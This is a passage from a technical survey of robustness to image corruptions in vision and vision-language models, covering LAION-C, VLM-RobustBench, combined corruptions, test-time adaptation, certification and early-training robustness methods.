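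Model rankings change only moderately between ImageNet-C and LAION-C, whereas they should have changed a lot if familiarity explained most of the differences between models on ImageNet-C. Among 40 models with at least 60% accuracy on ImageNet-C, the rank correlation (Kendall's tau) was 0.66. Without ties, this means that about 83% of pairs of models came in the same order on both tests. ImageNet-C was therefore still useful for predicting which models would handle LAION-C's stranger images, though perhaps only because generally stronger models did better on both.

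### Can anyone still recognise the objects?

A score of 57% could mean that the model is weak or that the distortion has made the object unrecognizable. To find out which, Li and colleagues tested people and also fine-tuned ViT-H on more than 336,000 ImageNet training images with the same six distortions. The table gives percent accuracy, averaged over the five levels. "Best model" is the highest score in their main results without this fine-tuning.

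| Distortion | ViT-H before | ViT-H after | Best model | Best person | Average person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 45.2 | 80.6 | 53.6 | 58.0 | 50.8 |
| Vertical Lines | 51.2 | 93.6 | 58.2 | 55.3 | 43.6 |
| Glitched | 69.8 | 96.8 | 78.2 | 78.7 | 71.0 |
| Luminance Checkerboard | 88.2 | 97.8 | 98.6 | 63.4 | 53.1 |
| Geometric Shapes | 64.4 | 89.8 | 81.0 | 40.4 | 34.3 |
| Stickers | 24.6 | 67.4 | 53.4 | 35.7 | 29.1 |

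Fine-tuning helped with every distortion, so most of the images still contain enough information to identify the class. At the strongest level of Vertical Lines, accuracy rose from 19.4% to 90.0%. At the strongest level of Mosaic, it rose only from 14.7% to 47.7%, so some of those images may be impossible to classify. The results for Stickers are less certain because the accuracies that Li and colleagues list for its five levels average 45.4% before fine-tuning and 61.0% after, which doesn't match their summary. The figures for Geometric Shapes before fine-tuning don't match either.

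Li and colleagues describe the fine-tuned accuracies as an upper limit that no ordinary model should be expected to reach. However, one model scored 98.6% on Luminance Checkerboard, above the limit of 97.8%, so the figures are better read as estimates. The experiment also shows how quickly LAION-C would lose its value as a test if its images entered the training data. Li and colleagues ask others not to train on it, but anyone who collects web images at scale could include LAION-C images by accident.

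To compare the models with people, Li and colleagues tested 20 students and excluded one who was extremely tired. The students sat in a dark cabin and saw each picture for 2.5 seconds, then had two seconds to click on one of 16 icons. They practised with other distortions and could earn a bonus for high accuracy. The remaining 19 then each judged ten blocks of 60 images, for a total of 11,400 trials. Each set of five blocks used a single distortion, so about six people judged each distortion, and "best person" means the best of those six.

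The best models did far better than people on the checkerboard and on the two distortions that cover the object. People and models were close on the other three, though the best person was 4.4 points ahead on Mosaic. People also did better than every model at the strongest level of Vertical Lines. In the 2018 experiments by Geirhos and colleagues, networks did close to chance on kinds of noise they hadn't trained on, so the newer models show progress even if LAION-C is not entirely new to them.

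Similar accuracy doesn't mean that people and models recognise the pictures in the same way. Li and colleagues measured how often a person and a model were both right or both wrong on the same image, and corrected for chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed share of agreement and $p_e$ is the share expected if the person's and the model's mistakes were unrelated. If a person is right on 60% of the images and a model on 70%, they agree by chance on $0.6\times0.7+0.4\times0.3=54\%$. If they actually agree on 66%, $\kappa$ is $0.12/0.46$, or about 0.26. For the tested models, $\kappa$ was at most about 0.45, where 1 would mean mistakes on exactly the same images. No two people saw the same image, so the study can't measure how well people agree with one another. Some of the disagreement between people and models may just be the ordinary difference between any two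 observers.

Li and colleagues suspect that models recognize covered objects partly by using the background. At the strongest level, the stickers hide about 92% of the object. A model may then guess "boat" from visible water, which is scored as correct on LAION-C, but a model that relies on water could miss a boat on a trailer.

### Unusual distortions and ordinary use

LAION-C avoids familiar corruptions by using images that cameras hardly ever produce. Stickers and Geometric Shapes somewhat resemble an object blocking the view, and Glitched somewhat resembles a transmission fault. But even the weakest stickers cover about 66% of the object, and no common camera fault turns a photograph into a mosaic of other photographs. A high score is therefore evidence that a model handles strange images in general, but only weak evidence of how accurate it will be with a dirty lens.

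Koddenbrock and colleagues instead choose corruptions to suit the application, whether or not they are new to the model. Their software can also compute a flip probability between each original image and its corrupted copies, which is useful to the many operators who have no correct labels for their images.

In a comparison of three models that match images with text, CLIP, trained on 400 million image-text pairs, was the most robust overall, while ALIGN, trained on more than a billion, was the least. SigLIP did better than CLIP in some applications by relative measures. A larger training set alone therefore does not guarantee robustness, although the models also differ in architecture and training method.

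When choosing a camera system, testing the model on the corruptions expected in use is more useful than testing it on LAION-C, even if its training data included thousands of similar pictures. LAION-C is more useful for checking a developer's claim that a model generalises beyond its training data.

### Models that answer questions about images

Vision-language models can sometimes work out an answer from the question alone. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) corrected for this in a test of 11 models with up to 30 billion parameters from the Qwen, InternVL, Molmo and Gemma families. It used 49 corruption types, 42 at three strengths and seven with a single setting, for 133 settings in all. The questions came from MMBench, which depends heavily on the picture, and MMMU-Pro, which requires more specialist knowledge and reasoning.

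They first measure how much the picture helps on clean images:

$$\mathrm{VG}=\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{clean}}-\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{no image}}$$

This difference is the visual gain. The relative corruption error is the share of it that a corruption removes:

$$\mathrm{RCE}=\frac{\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{clean}}-\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\mathrm{VG}}\times100\%$$

Qwen3-VL-8B, for example, answered 90.2% of the MMBench questions correctly with the picture and 42.0% without it, a visual gain of 48.2 points. The worst corruption lowered its accuracy by 30.2 points, or 63% of that gain. A loss of 100% would mean that the model did no better with the corrupted picture than with no picture.

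The correction becomes unreliable when the visual gain is small. On MMMU-Pro, Qwen3-VL-4B scored only 7.1 points higher with images than without them, and the worst corruption lowered its score by 7.4 points. This puts its RCE above 100%, which Saxena and colleagues describe as a corrupted image being worse than no image, but the difference amounts to one or two questions. Its average RCE was −6.8%, which would mean that corruption improved its answers.

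On MMBench, a few corruptions caused most of the large drops in accuracy. The table gives the average drop for the nine models in the main comparison, which answered without written reasoning.

| Corruption | Setting | Points lost |
|---|---|---|
| Upsampling (enlargement) | strongest | 30.7 |
| Elastic transformation | strongest | 25.3 |
| Zoom blur | strongest | 11.7 |
| Vertical flip | single setting | 10.3 |
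| Colour inversion | single setting | 10.1 |
| Glass blur | weakest | 8.1 |
| Glass blur | strongest | 5.7 |

Even the strongest JPEG compression lowered the scores of the Qwen and InternVL models by less than one point on average. Saxena and colleagues conclude that the models are vulnerable to changes in spatial structure, perhaps because their image encoders divide pictures into patches. The models could also handle compression better than warping because compressed pictures are much more common online than warped ones.

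Either explanation is hard to confirm because the noise and compression tested were mild. The strongest Gaussian noise, with a standard deviation of 0.10, and the strongest JPEG compression both fall between the two weakest levels in ImageNet-C. The models might look less robust to noise and compression at ImageNet-C's higher severities.

The list of settings gives upsampling factors of 1.5, 3 and 6 but doesn't specify whether the enlarged images are cropped. Enlarging an image shouldn't remove any detail, but cropping a sixfold enlargement to the original size would leave only one thirty-sixth of the scene. Testers should also inspect the upsampled images before concluding that the models perform poorly on resized images.

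The odd result for glass blur may also come from the code. The settings in VLM-RobustBench change only the amount of blur. If the swapping of nearby pixels stays the same, a stronger blur may smooth away some of the damage the swapping causes.

A corruption should leave the correct answer unchanged, but flips and colour inversion can change it. A horizontal flip moves a cup from the left to the right, and inversion turns a white car black. The benchmark keeps the original answer, so a model that describes the altered picture correctly is marked wrong. Testers should leave out such questions or correct the expected answers before scoring the model.

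Saxena and colleagues also report an mCE, with Gemma 3 as the baseline instead of AlexNet. Qwen3-VL-30B had the best mCE on MMBench, at 62.9%. Its error on clean images was already 63% of Gemma's, so its low mCE mainly reflects better general accuracy. Its average RCE was 3.5%, compared with 6.4% for Gemma, which is better evidence that corruption harmed it less.

Written reasoning did not compensate for image corruption. The version of Qwen3-VL-8B that reasons before answering scored 50.0% on the clean MMMU-Pro questions, compared with 35.2% for the version that answers directly. Under the strongest upsampling, the reasoning version lost 23.1 points and the direct version lost 8.9.

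## The cost of covering an open-ended set of shifts

Every method described so far trains a network on a finite sample of image corruptions, whether a programmer wrote them or a web crawl collected them, but cameras keep producing others. A common objection is that nobody can list every corruption in advance, and that the list grows much faster once corruptions combine. The objection is less serious the further a network generalises beyond the corruptions it has seen.

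### The coverage argument

Written out, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Natural shifts have no complete list.
2. Corruptions combine, so each new one multiplies the conditions a network may meet.
3. Training protects a network only against changes that resemble its training samples.
4. Therefore no list of training corruptions can guarantee robustness.

Most people would agree that the list of corruptions is incomplete, since any new lens, compression format or photo filter can add to it. A small set of basic corruptions might still be enough to build all the others. Mason, Sasaki and colleagues (2023) say in *Modularity Trumps Invariance for Compositional Robustness* that nobody knows whether a set small enough to be practical exists.

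The effect of combining corruptions depends on the order in which they are applied. In a camera, the lens blurs the scene before the sensor adds noise, so the noise stays sharp. If a program adds the noise first and then blurs the image by averaging over a disc with a radius of three pixels, each average covers about 28 pixels, and independent noise shrinks to roughly a fifth of its original strength. *TESTNAV* (2026), which presents a method for testing combined changes, points out that ImageNet-C's scores can't capture such interactions because its functions apply one corruption at a time.

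The third premise depends on what counts as resemblance. Geirhos and colleagues trained networks on one kind of noise, and the networks failed on another that looked almost the same to people. By contrast, Vasiljevic and colleagues found that training on camera shake gave most of the possible protection against defocus.

The conclusion follows if "guarantee" means robustness to every possible shift. Even the favourable theory of Calian and colleagues requires the training distortions to cover every corruption that can occur. Their proof applies only to two-class problems and assumes that some setting of the network's weights classifies every image correctly. The result is for training data that grow without limit, so it doesn't show how much data is needed.

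### Counting the combinations

ImageNet-C has 15 corruption types at five severities each, or 75 conditions. Applying two different types in sequence gives 75 × 70 = 5,250 ordered pairs, and adding a third type gives 5,250 × 65 = 341,250 ordered triples. An ordinary training run of 90 epochs over 1.28 million photographs uses about 115 million training samples. The table divides these samples evenly among the conditions in each row.

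| Corruptions per image | Conditions | Training samples per condition | Test images, at 50,000 per condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75 | 1.5 million | 3.75 million |
| 2 | 5,250 | 22,000 | 263 million |
| 3 | 341,250 | 340 | 17 billion |
| 4 | 20.5 million | 6 | 1 trillion |

Doubling the training time only doubles the samples per condition, while each further corruption divides them by 60 to 70.

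Long combinations may be rare, however. Suppose each of the 15 types independently affects 5% of photographs. Then 46% of photographs have no corruption, 37% have one, 13% have two and fewer than 4% have three or more. Real corruptions are not independent, since a dark room causes both noise and motion blur, so combinations are probably more common than these figures suggest. The calculation still shows that a network can classify most photographs correctly without handling most rows of the table.

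The main reply to the argument is that a network doesn't have to learn each condition separately. Mintun and colleagues found that 1,000 random AugMix transformations trained a network as well as millions did, and that a network often needed only rare examples of a corruption. If a network trained on noise and blur separately can also classify photographs with both, the amount of training needed grows with the number of kinds of change, not with the number of combinations.

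### Experiments on unseen combinations

Mason and colleagues trained networks on clean images and on images with one of six changes: low contrast, Gaussian blur, impulse noise, colour inversion, a 90-degree rotation or a swirl. They then tested the networks on 160 combinations of two to six of these changes, none of which had appeared in training. The images were handwritten characters, CIFAR-10 photographs and the faces of 388 people.

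Ordinary training gave accuracy far above chance on pairs of changes and fairly good accuracy on triples. On combinations of five or six, the networks rarely did better than chance. Generalisation therefore reduces the number of conditions that training must include, but it weakens as combinations get longer. Even on pairs, ordinary training never matched the accuracy on clean images, including when colour inversion was combined with rotation, although neither change destroys information.

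Training a network to produce similar features for the same image under different corruptions helped only slightly. A modular network did better in almost every comparison. It has a separate block of layers for each corruption, trained to turn the features of the corrupted image back into those of the clean one. For a blurred, inverted image, the tester switches on the blur and inversion blocks. The tester must therefore know which corruptions are present, which an operator usually doesn't.

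Mason and colleagues also report that the modular network's results varied a lot between training runs, and their main charts show one chosen run out of three. They did not test whether people could recognise the images with five or six changes. Some of those images must still have contained usable information, because a chain of networks that undid the changes one at a time often beat the other methods on the longest combinations.

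More realistic mixtures give a more favourable result. *SpaceDG* (2026), a test of spatial reasoning about pictures, includes six mixtures, such as night capture, a wet lens in motion and a compressed portrait. Each combines one main flaw at its usual strength with milder ones. Training on degraded images improved results on the mixtures too, most clearly for hazy distant views, compressed portraits and motion combined with defocus. The task isn't classification, but the mixtures are closer to what a camera produces than a swirl applied to an inverted, rotated image.

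### What training and testing cost

The computation required depends more on the training method than on the number of shifts on the list. Hendrycks and colleagues describe AugMix's overhead as limited, which is true of the mixing itself. But the consistency loss requires the network to process the original and two altered copies of each photograph, and they trained on ImageNet for 180 epochs. The network therefore processed about 690 million images, six times as many as in an ordinary 90-epoch run. Using one altered copy instead of two would reduce the total by a third but gave worse results, and adding a third altered copy helped little.

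Much of DeepAugment's extra computation happens before training, when it produces about 2.6 million distorted images. A laboratory only has to generate these images once, because later classifiers can reuse them. Each training pass through the originals and both distorted copies of each image still takes three times as long as a pass through the originals alone.

AdA repeats its search for a harmful distortion throughout training. Each step of the search needs a forward and a backward pass through both the image-to-image network and the classifier. If the change to any layer then exceeds the limit, the program scales it back. With nine such steps, the classifier would process each photograph ten times, counting the final training step. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that adversarial training on pixels takes about ten times as long as ordinary training.

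Such training can also reduce accuracy on clean images, as AdA did with some of its networks. In the CIFAR-10 experiments by Hendrycks and colleagues, adversarial training lowered the average error on corrupted images from 29.0% to 27.2% but raised the clean error from 5.4% to 17.3%. By the break-even formula used earlier for AdA, adversarial training lowers the overall error only if more than 87% of the images are corrupted.

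Improving performance on one corruption can also worsen it on another, as when training with noise hurt performance on fog and contrast. Adding Stylized-ImageNet to AugMix lowered the corruption error for snow from 75% to 66% but raised it for zoom blur from 66% to 72%. It also lowered mCE but raised clean error. The benefits of different methods therefore don't simply add up when they are combined to cover more corruptions.

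Testing every combination is impractical, as the last column of the table shows, but a random sample is enough to estimate average accuracy. If each of the 50,000 validation images gets one randomly chosen pair of corruptions, the average accuracy has a standard error of at most 0.22 percentage points. Each pair appears only nine or ten times, so the sample provides almost no information about individual pairs. Finding disastrous pairs requires testing fewer pairs on more images each. If one pair in a hundred is disastrous, a random sample of 300 pairs has a 95% chance of including at least one, and testing each pair on 200 images would require 60,000 test images. *TESTNAV* instead searches the combinations within a fixed budget.

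### Adapting to the corruption when it arrives

An operator can adjust the network after a corruption appears, which avoids having to predict it. The simplest method uses batch normalisation, which subtracts a mean from a layer's signals and divides by a standard deviation, separately for each feature map. The mean and standard deviation are normally stored during training, and they no longer fit if a corruption changes the signals.

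Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, replace the stored values as follows:

1. Collect $n$ unlabelled test images with the same corruption.
2. Pass them through the network and compute the mean $\mu_t$ and variance $\sigma_t^2$ of each feature map.
3. Blend these with the training values $\mu_s$ and $\sigma_s^2$.
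4. Normalise with the blended values and classify the images.

$$w=\frac{n}{N+n},\qquad \bar\mu=(1-w)\,\mu_s+w\,\mu_t,\qquad \bar\sigma^2=(1-w)\,\sigma_s^2+w\,\sigma_t^2$$

Here $w$ is the weight given to the test images, and $N$ sets how much the training values count. The mean of only a few test images is unreliable, and a larger $N$ reduces its effect.

Suppose a feature map had a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 2 in training, so a signal of 6 was normalized to $(6-4)/2=1$. A corruption then lowers the mean to 2 and the standard deviation to 0.5, and the same part of the object produces a signal of 2.5. Normalizing with the stored training statistics gives $(2.5-4)/2=-0.75$, as if the feature were weaker than average. Normalizing with the statistics of the corrupted images gives $(2.5-2)/0.5=1$, the same as before the corruption. With $N=16$ and 48 test images, the blended mean is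 2.5 and the result is 0, so the correction is partial.

This method changes no weights and requires no labels. The table gives mean corruption error (mCE) on ImageNet-C. The last column shows results when the network used at least 4,096 images of each corruption at each severity.

| Network and training | Fixed | 8 images | Thousands of images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 76.7 | 65.0 | 62.2 |
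| ResNet-50, AugMix | 65.3 | 55.4 | 51.0 |
| ResNet-50, DeepAugment and AugMix | 53.6 | 48.4 | 45.4 |
| ResNeXt-101, DeepAugment and AugMix | 44.5 | 40.7 | 38.0 |

For the ordinary ResNet-50, this adjustment reduced corruption error more than training with AugMix did. Using a single image lowered its mCE to 71.4%, and most of the remaining gain came with 32 to 64 images. Without the training values in the blend, the network needed about eight images before it beat the fixed version. *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness* (2020) independently reports large gains from the same kind of correction.

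Most of this benefit depends on the images in a batch sharing a corruption. When Schneider and colleagues shuffled all corruptions and severities together, adaptation lowered ResNet-50's error only from 61.1% to 60.9%. A ResNet-50 trained with Fixup, which does not use batch normalisation, had an error of 56.8% on the same mixture and almost the same error as the standard network on clean images. Adaptation therefore suits a camera in an hours-long snowstorm, but not a website that receives unrelated photographs. Adaptation lowered the error on ImageNet-R by 3.9 points but did not help on ImageNetV2, and the error on ImageNet-A stayed above 99%.

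The same statistics can also warn an operator that conditions have changed. If the signals follow normal distributions, the Wasserstein distance between the old and new ones is

$$W=\sqrt{(\mu_s-\mu_t)^2+(\sigma_s-\sigma_t)^2}$$

In the example above, it is $\sqrt{4+2.25}=2.5$. Schneider and colleagues averaged a normalised version of it over the network's layers and found that this average rose with the error rate. Within a known corruption type, it predicted accuracy to within one or two percentage points on average. When they fitted the relationship on a related validation corruption, the predictions were typically off by 5 to 15 points, which is too imprecise for measuring accuracy but possibly good enough for an alarm.

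### Self-training and how it fails

Self-training goes further and changes some of the network's weights, using its own predictions in place of labels. Tent, a method from 2020, updates the scale and shift that follow each normalisation step so as to lower the entropy of the predictions:

$$H(p)=-\sum_k p_k\ln p_k$$

Probabilities of 0.6 for toucan and 0.4 for hornbill have an entropy of 0.67, while probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 have an entropy of 0.33. Lowering the entropy therefore raises the probability of the class the network already ranks first. This helps if that class is usually correct, but the formula has no term that corrects a wrong prediction.

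Nam and colleagues measured this effect in 2025 on CIFAR-10-C images with Gaussian noise. The mismatch between the network's confidence and its accuracy had tripled by the end of adaptation with Tent, even though the corruption never changed. An operator who sends only uncertain cases to a person would then miss more errors.

Accuracy can also collapse. Zeng, Bao and colleagues (2026) applied Tent to a CLIP model in *Subspace Alignment for Vision-Language Model Test-time Adaptation*. The table shows accuracy in percent.

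| Test | Fixed model | Tent |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C, average of 15 types | 24.5 | 25.2 |
| ImageNet-C, Gaussian noise | 11.1 | 5.2 |
| ImageNet-C, low contrast | 17.3 | 22.5 |
| CIFAR-10-C, average of 15 types | 61.2 | 61.9 |
| CIFAR-10-C, Gaussian noise | 37.9 | 15.4 |
| CIFAR-10-C, low contrast | 62.4 | 80.7 |

The averages rose slightly while accuracy under Gaussian noise fell by more than half. Poor starting accuracy can't fully explain the drop, because Tent improved accuracy under elastic transformation on ImageNet-C, where the fixed model classified only 12.7% of images correctly. Zeng and colleagues propose first aligning the image features with those of the class names, which raised accuracy under Gaussian noise to 21.2% on ImageNet-C and 60.2% on CIFAR-10-C.

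Errors can also build up over a long stream of images. *RDumb* (2023) deals with this by returning the network to its original state at regular intervals. The accompanying CCC benchmark changes its corruptions gradually, with 20 preset values for each setting, according to *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (2024). But resetting also discards what the network has learned about the current conditions. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) reports a sharp fall in accuracy after each reset, and notes that no single interval is likely to suit every stream. It also finds that errors build up over long streams of ImageNet-R and DomainNet images, so the problem isn't limited to simulated corruptions. The problem persists in newer methods that steady the updates with a slowly changing second copy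 of the network.

These methods add computation to every batch processed after deployment, and self-training needs a backward pass as well as a forward one. They also make a pre-deployment score harder to interpret, because the network's weights will have changed by the time the next corruption appears.

### Larger models and more data

A larger network or training set also avoids a hand-written list of corruptions. Schneider and colleagues' mCE results allow a comparison with adaptation.

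| Network | Fixed | Adapted |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.7 | 62.2 |
| ResNet-101 | 69.0 | 59.1 |
| ResNet-152 | 69.3 | 58.0 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 66.6 | 56.7 |
| ResNeXt-101, trained on Instagram images | 51.7 | 51.6 |
| Largest Instagram-trained ResNeXt-101 | 45.7 | 47.3 |

Replacing ResNet-50 with ResNet-152 lowered mCE by 7.4 points, about half as much as adapting ResNet-50 did, and roughly tripled the computing needed to classify each image. Training on the Instagram images had a larger effect. After that training, adaptation did not improve the ResNeXt-101 and made the largest network slightly worse. Schneider and colleagues suggest that training on so many images had already removed much of the difference between the signals from clean and corrupted photographs.

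For most users, extra data is the cheapest option, because the developer pays for the training and the user downloads the result. But it still relies on examples for coverage, and even in a web collection, pictures become rarer as more flaws are combined. If one picture in 10,000 has heavy noise, one in 1,000 has fog, and the two are independent, a collection of 400 million contains about 40 pictures with both. Adding a third independent flaw that affects one picture in 1,000 reduces the expected number to 0.04. As Mason and colleagues note, nobody knows how large the space of combinations is or how densely a training set must sample it.

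### Guarantees for a single corruption

A certified guarantee is a proof that a classifier's answer stays the same for every strength of a corruption within some range. It covers every strength between ImageNet-C's five severities, which no test on samples can do. Randomised smoothing provides such a proof for simple corruptions.

Take a change of brightness that adds the same amount $b$ to every colour value, without cutting off values above 1. Instead of classifying the photograph once, the program classifies many copies with random values of $b$, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and returns the most common answer. If that answer has a probability of at least $p>\tfrac12$, it stays the most common one for every further brightness change smaller than

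$$r=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ again converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With $\sigma=0.1$ and $p=0.99$, the guaranteed range is 0.23 in either direction.

The program has to estimate $p$ from samples. To be 99.9% confident that $p$ is at least 0.99, it needs about 690 copies of the photograph that all receive the same answer, so certifying one photograph takes about 690 times as much computing as classifying it. The proof also relies on two brightness changes in a row being equal to a single brightness change. Similarly, two Gaussian blurs in a row equal one stronger blur, but glass blur and randomly drawn frost do not combine this way.

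The guarantee is also only that the network's answer won't change, so the answer may still be wrong. It applies only to the image change described by the formula in the proof, so a network certified against brightness changes has no certified protection against fog. Certification can replace thousands of tests for one known type of change, but someone still has to decide which types matter.

### Keeping robustness that appears early in training

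*Robustness Emerges Early in Training Dynamics, but Is Not Preserved* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, August 2026) raises the possibility that ordinary training produces some robustness on its own and then loses it. The study compared a network's internal features for clean and corrupted images throughout training. In the first layers, the two sets of features were most alike early in training and grew less similar later. AugMix, Mixup and a modern training recipe made the deeper layers more robust but hardly changed the first ones.

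Two proposed remedies are Early-Phase Stabilization (EPS) and Asymmetric Weight Reversion (AWR). EPS stops updating the first layers after a few epochs, while the rest of the network continues to train. AWR saves a copy of the first layers early in training, restores it later and then trains those layers very slowly. Neither needs corrupted images or extra parameters. For an ordinary ResNet-50, EPS raised accuracy on ImageNet-C from 39.2% to 42.5%, and AWR raised it to 43.1%.

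The next table averages their results for AWR over five ResNet-50 networks, each trained with a different technique, such as AugMix, CutMix or dropout.

| Measure | Average change with AWR |
|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | −2.2 points |
| mCE on ImageNet-C | −2.8 |
| mCE on ImageNetV2-C | −2.2 |
| mCE on 3D Common Corruptions | −0.2 |
| mCE on ImageNet-C-bar | +0.2 |

The gain on ImageNet-C corresponds to about 2.2 points of accuracy, the same as the loss on clean images, so overall accuracy is unchanged when half the images are corrupted. ImageNet-C-bar, whose corruptions differ most from the standard ones, showed no gain on average. EPS shows the same pattern. Results on a 100-class subset of ImageNet were better. With EPS, for example, the mCE of the small network Mambaout-femto fell from 54.7% to 50.8% on the matching version of ImageNet-C-bar, while its clean accuracy fell by 0.7 points.

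EPS and AWR can also be used with adaptation methods. At severity 5, EPS raised the accuracy of RMT, the best of the five adaptation methods in the study, from 42.2% to 43.8%, but it raised Tent's by only 0.1 points. Yang and colleagues describe their approach as practical but not a complete solution, because shifts in objects, context or sensors may reduce accuracy for reasons other than unstable first layers.

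One of their experiments leaves the explanation uncertain. Using a ResNet-18, they varied the epoch at which EPS freezes the first layers from 0 to 40, and robustness was slightly higher the earlier they froze these layers. Layers frozen at epoch 0 keep their random starting weights, so the benefit may come from limiting what the first layers learn rather than from preserving something they learned early.
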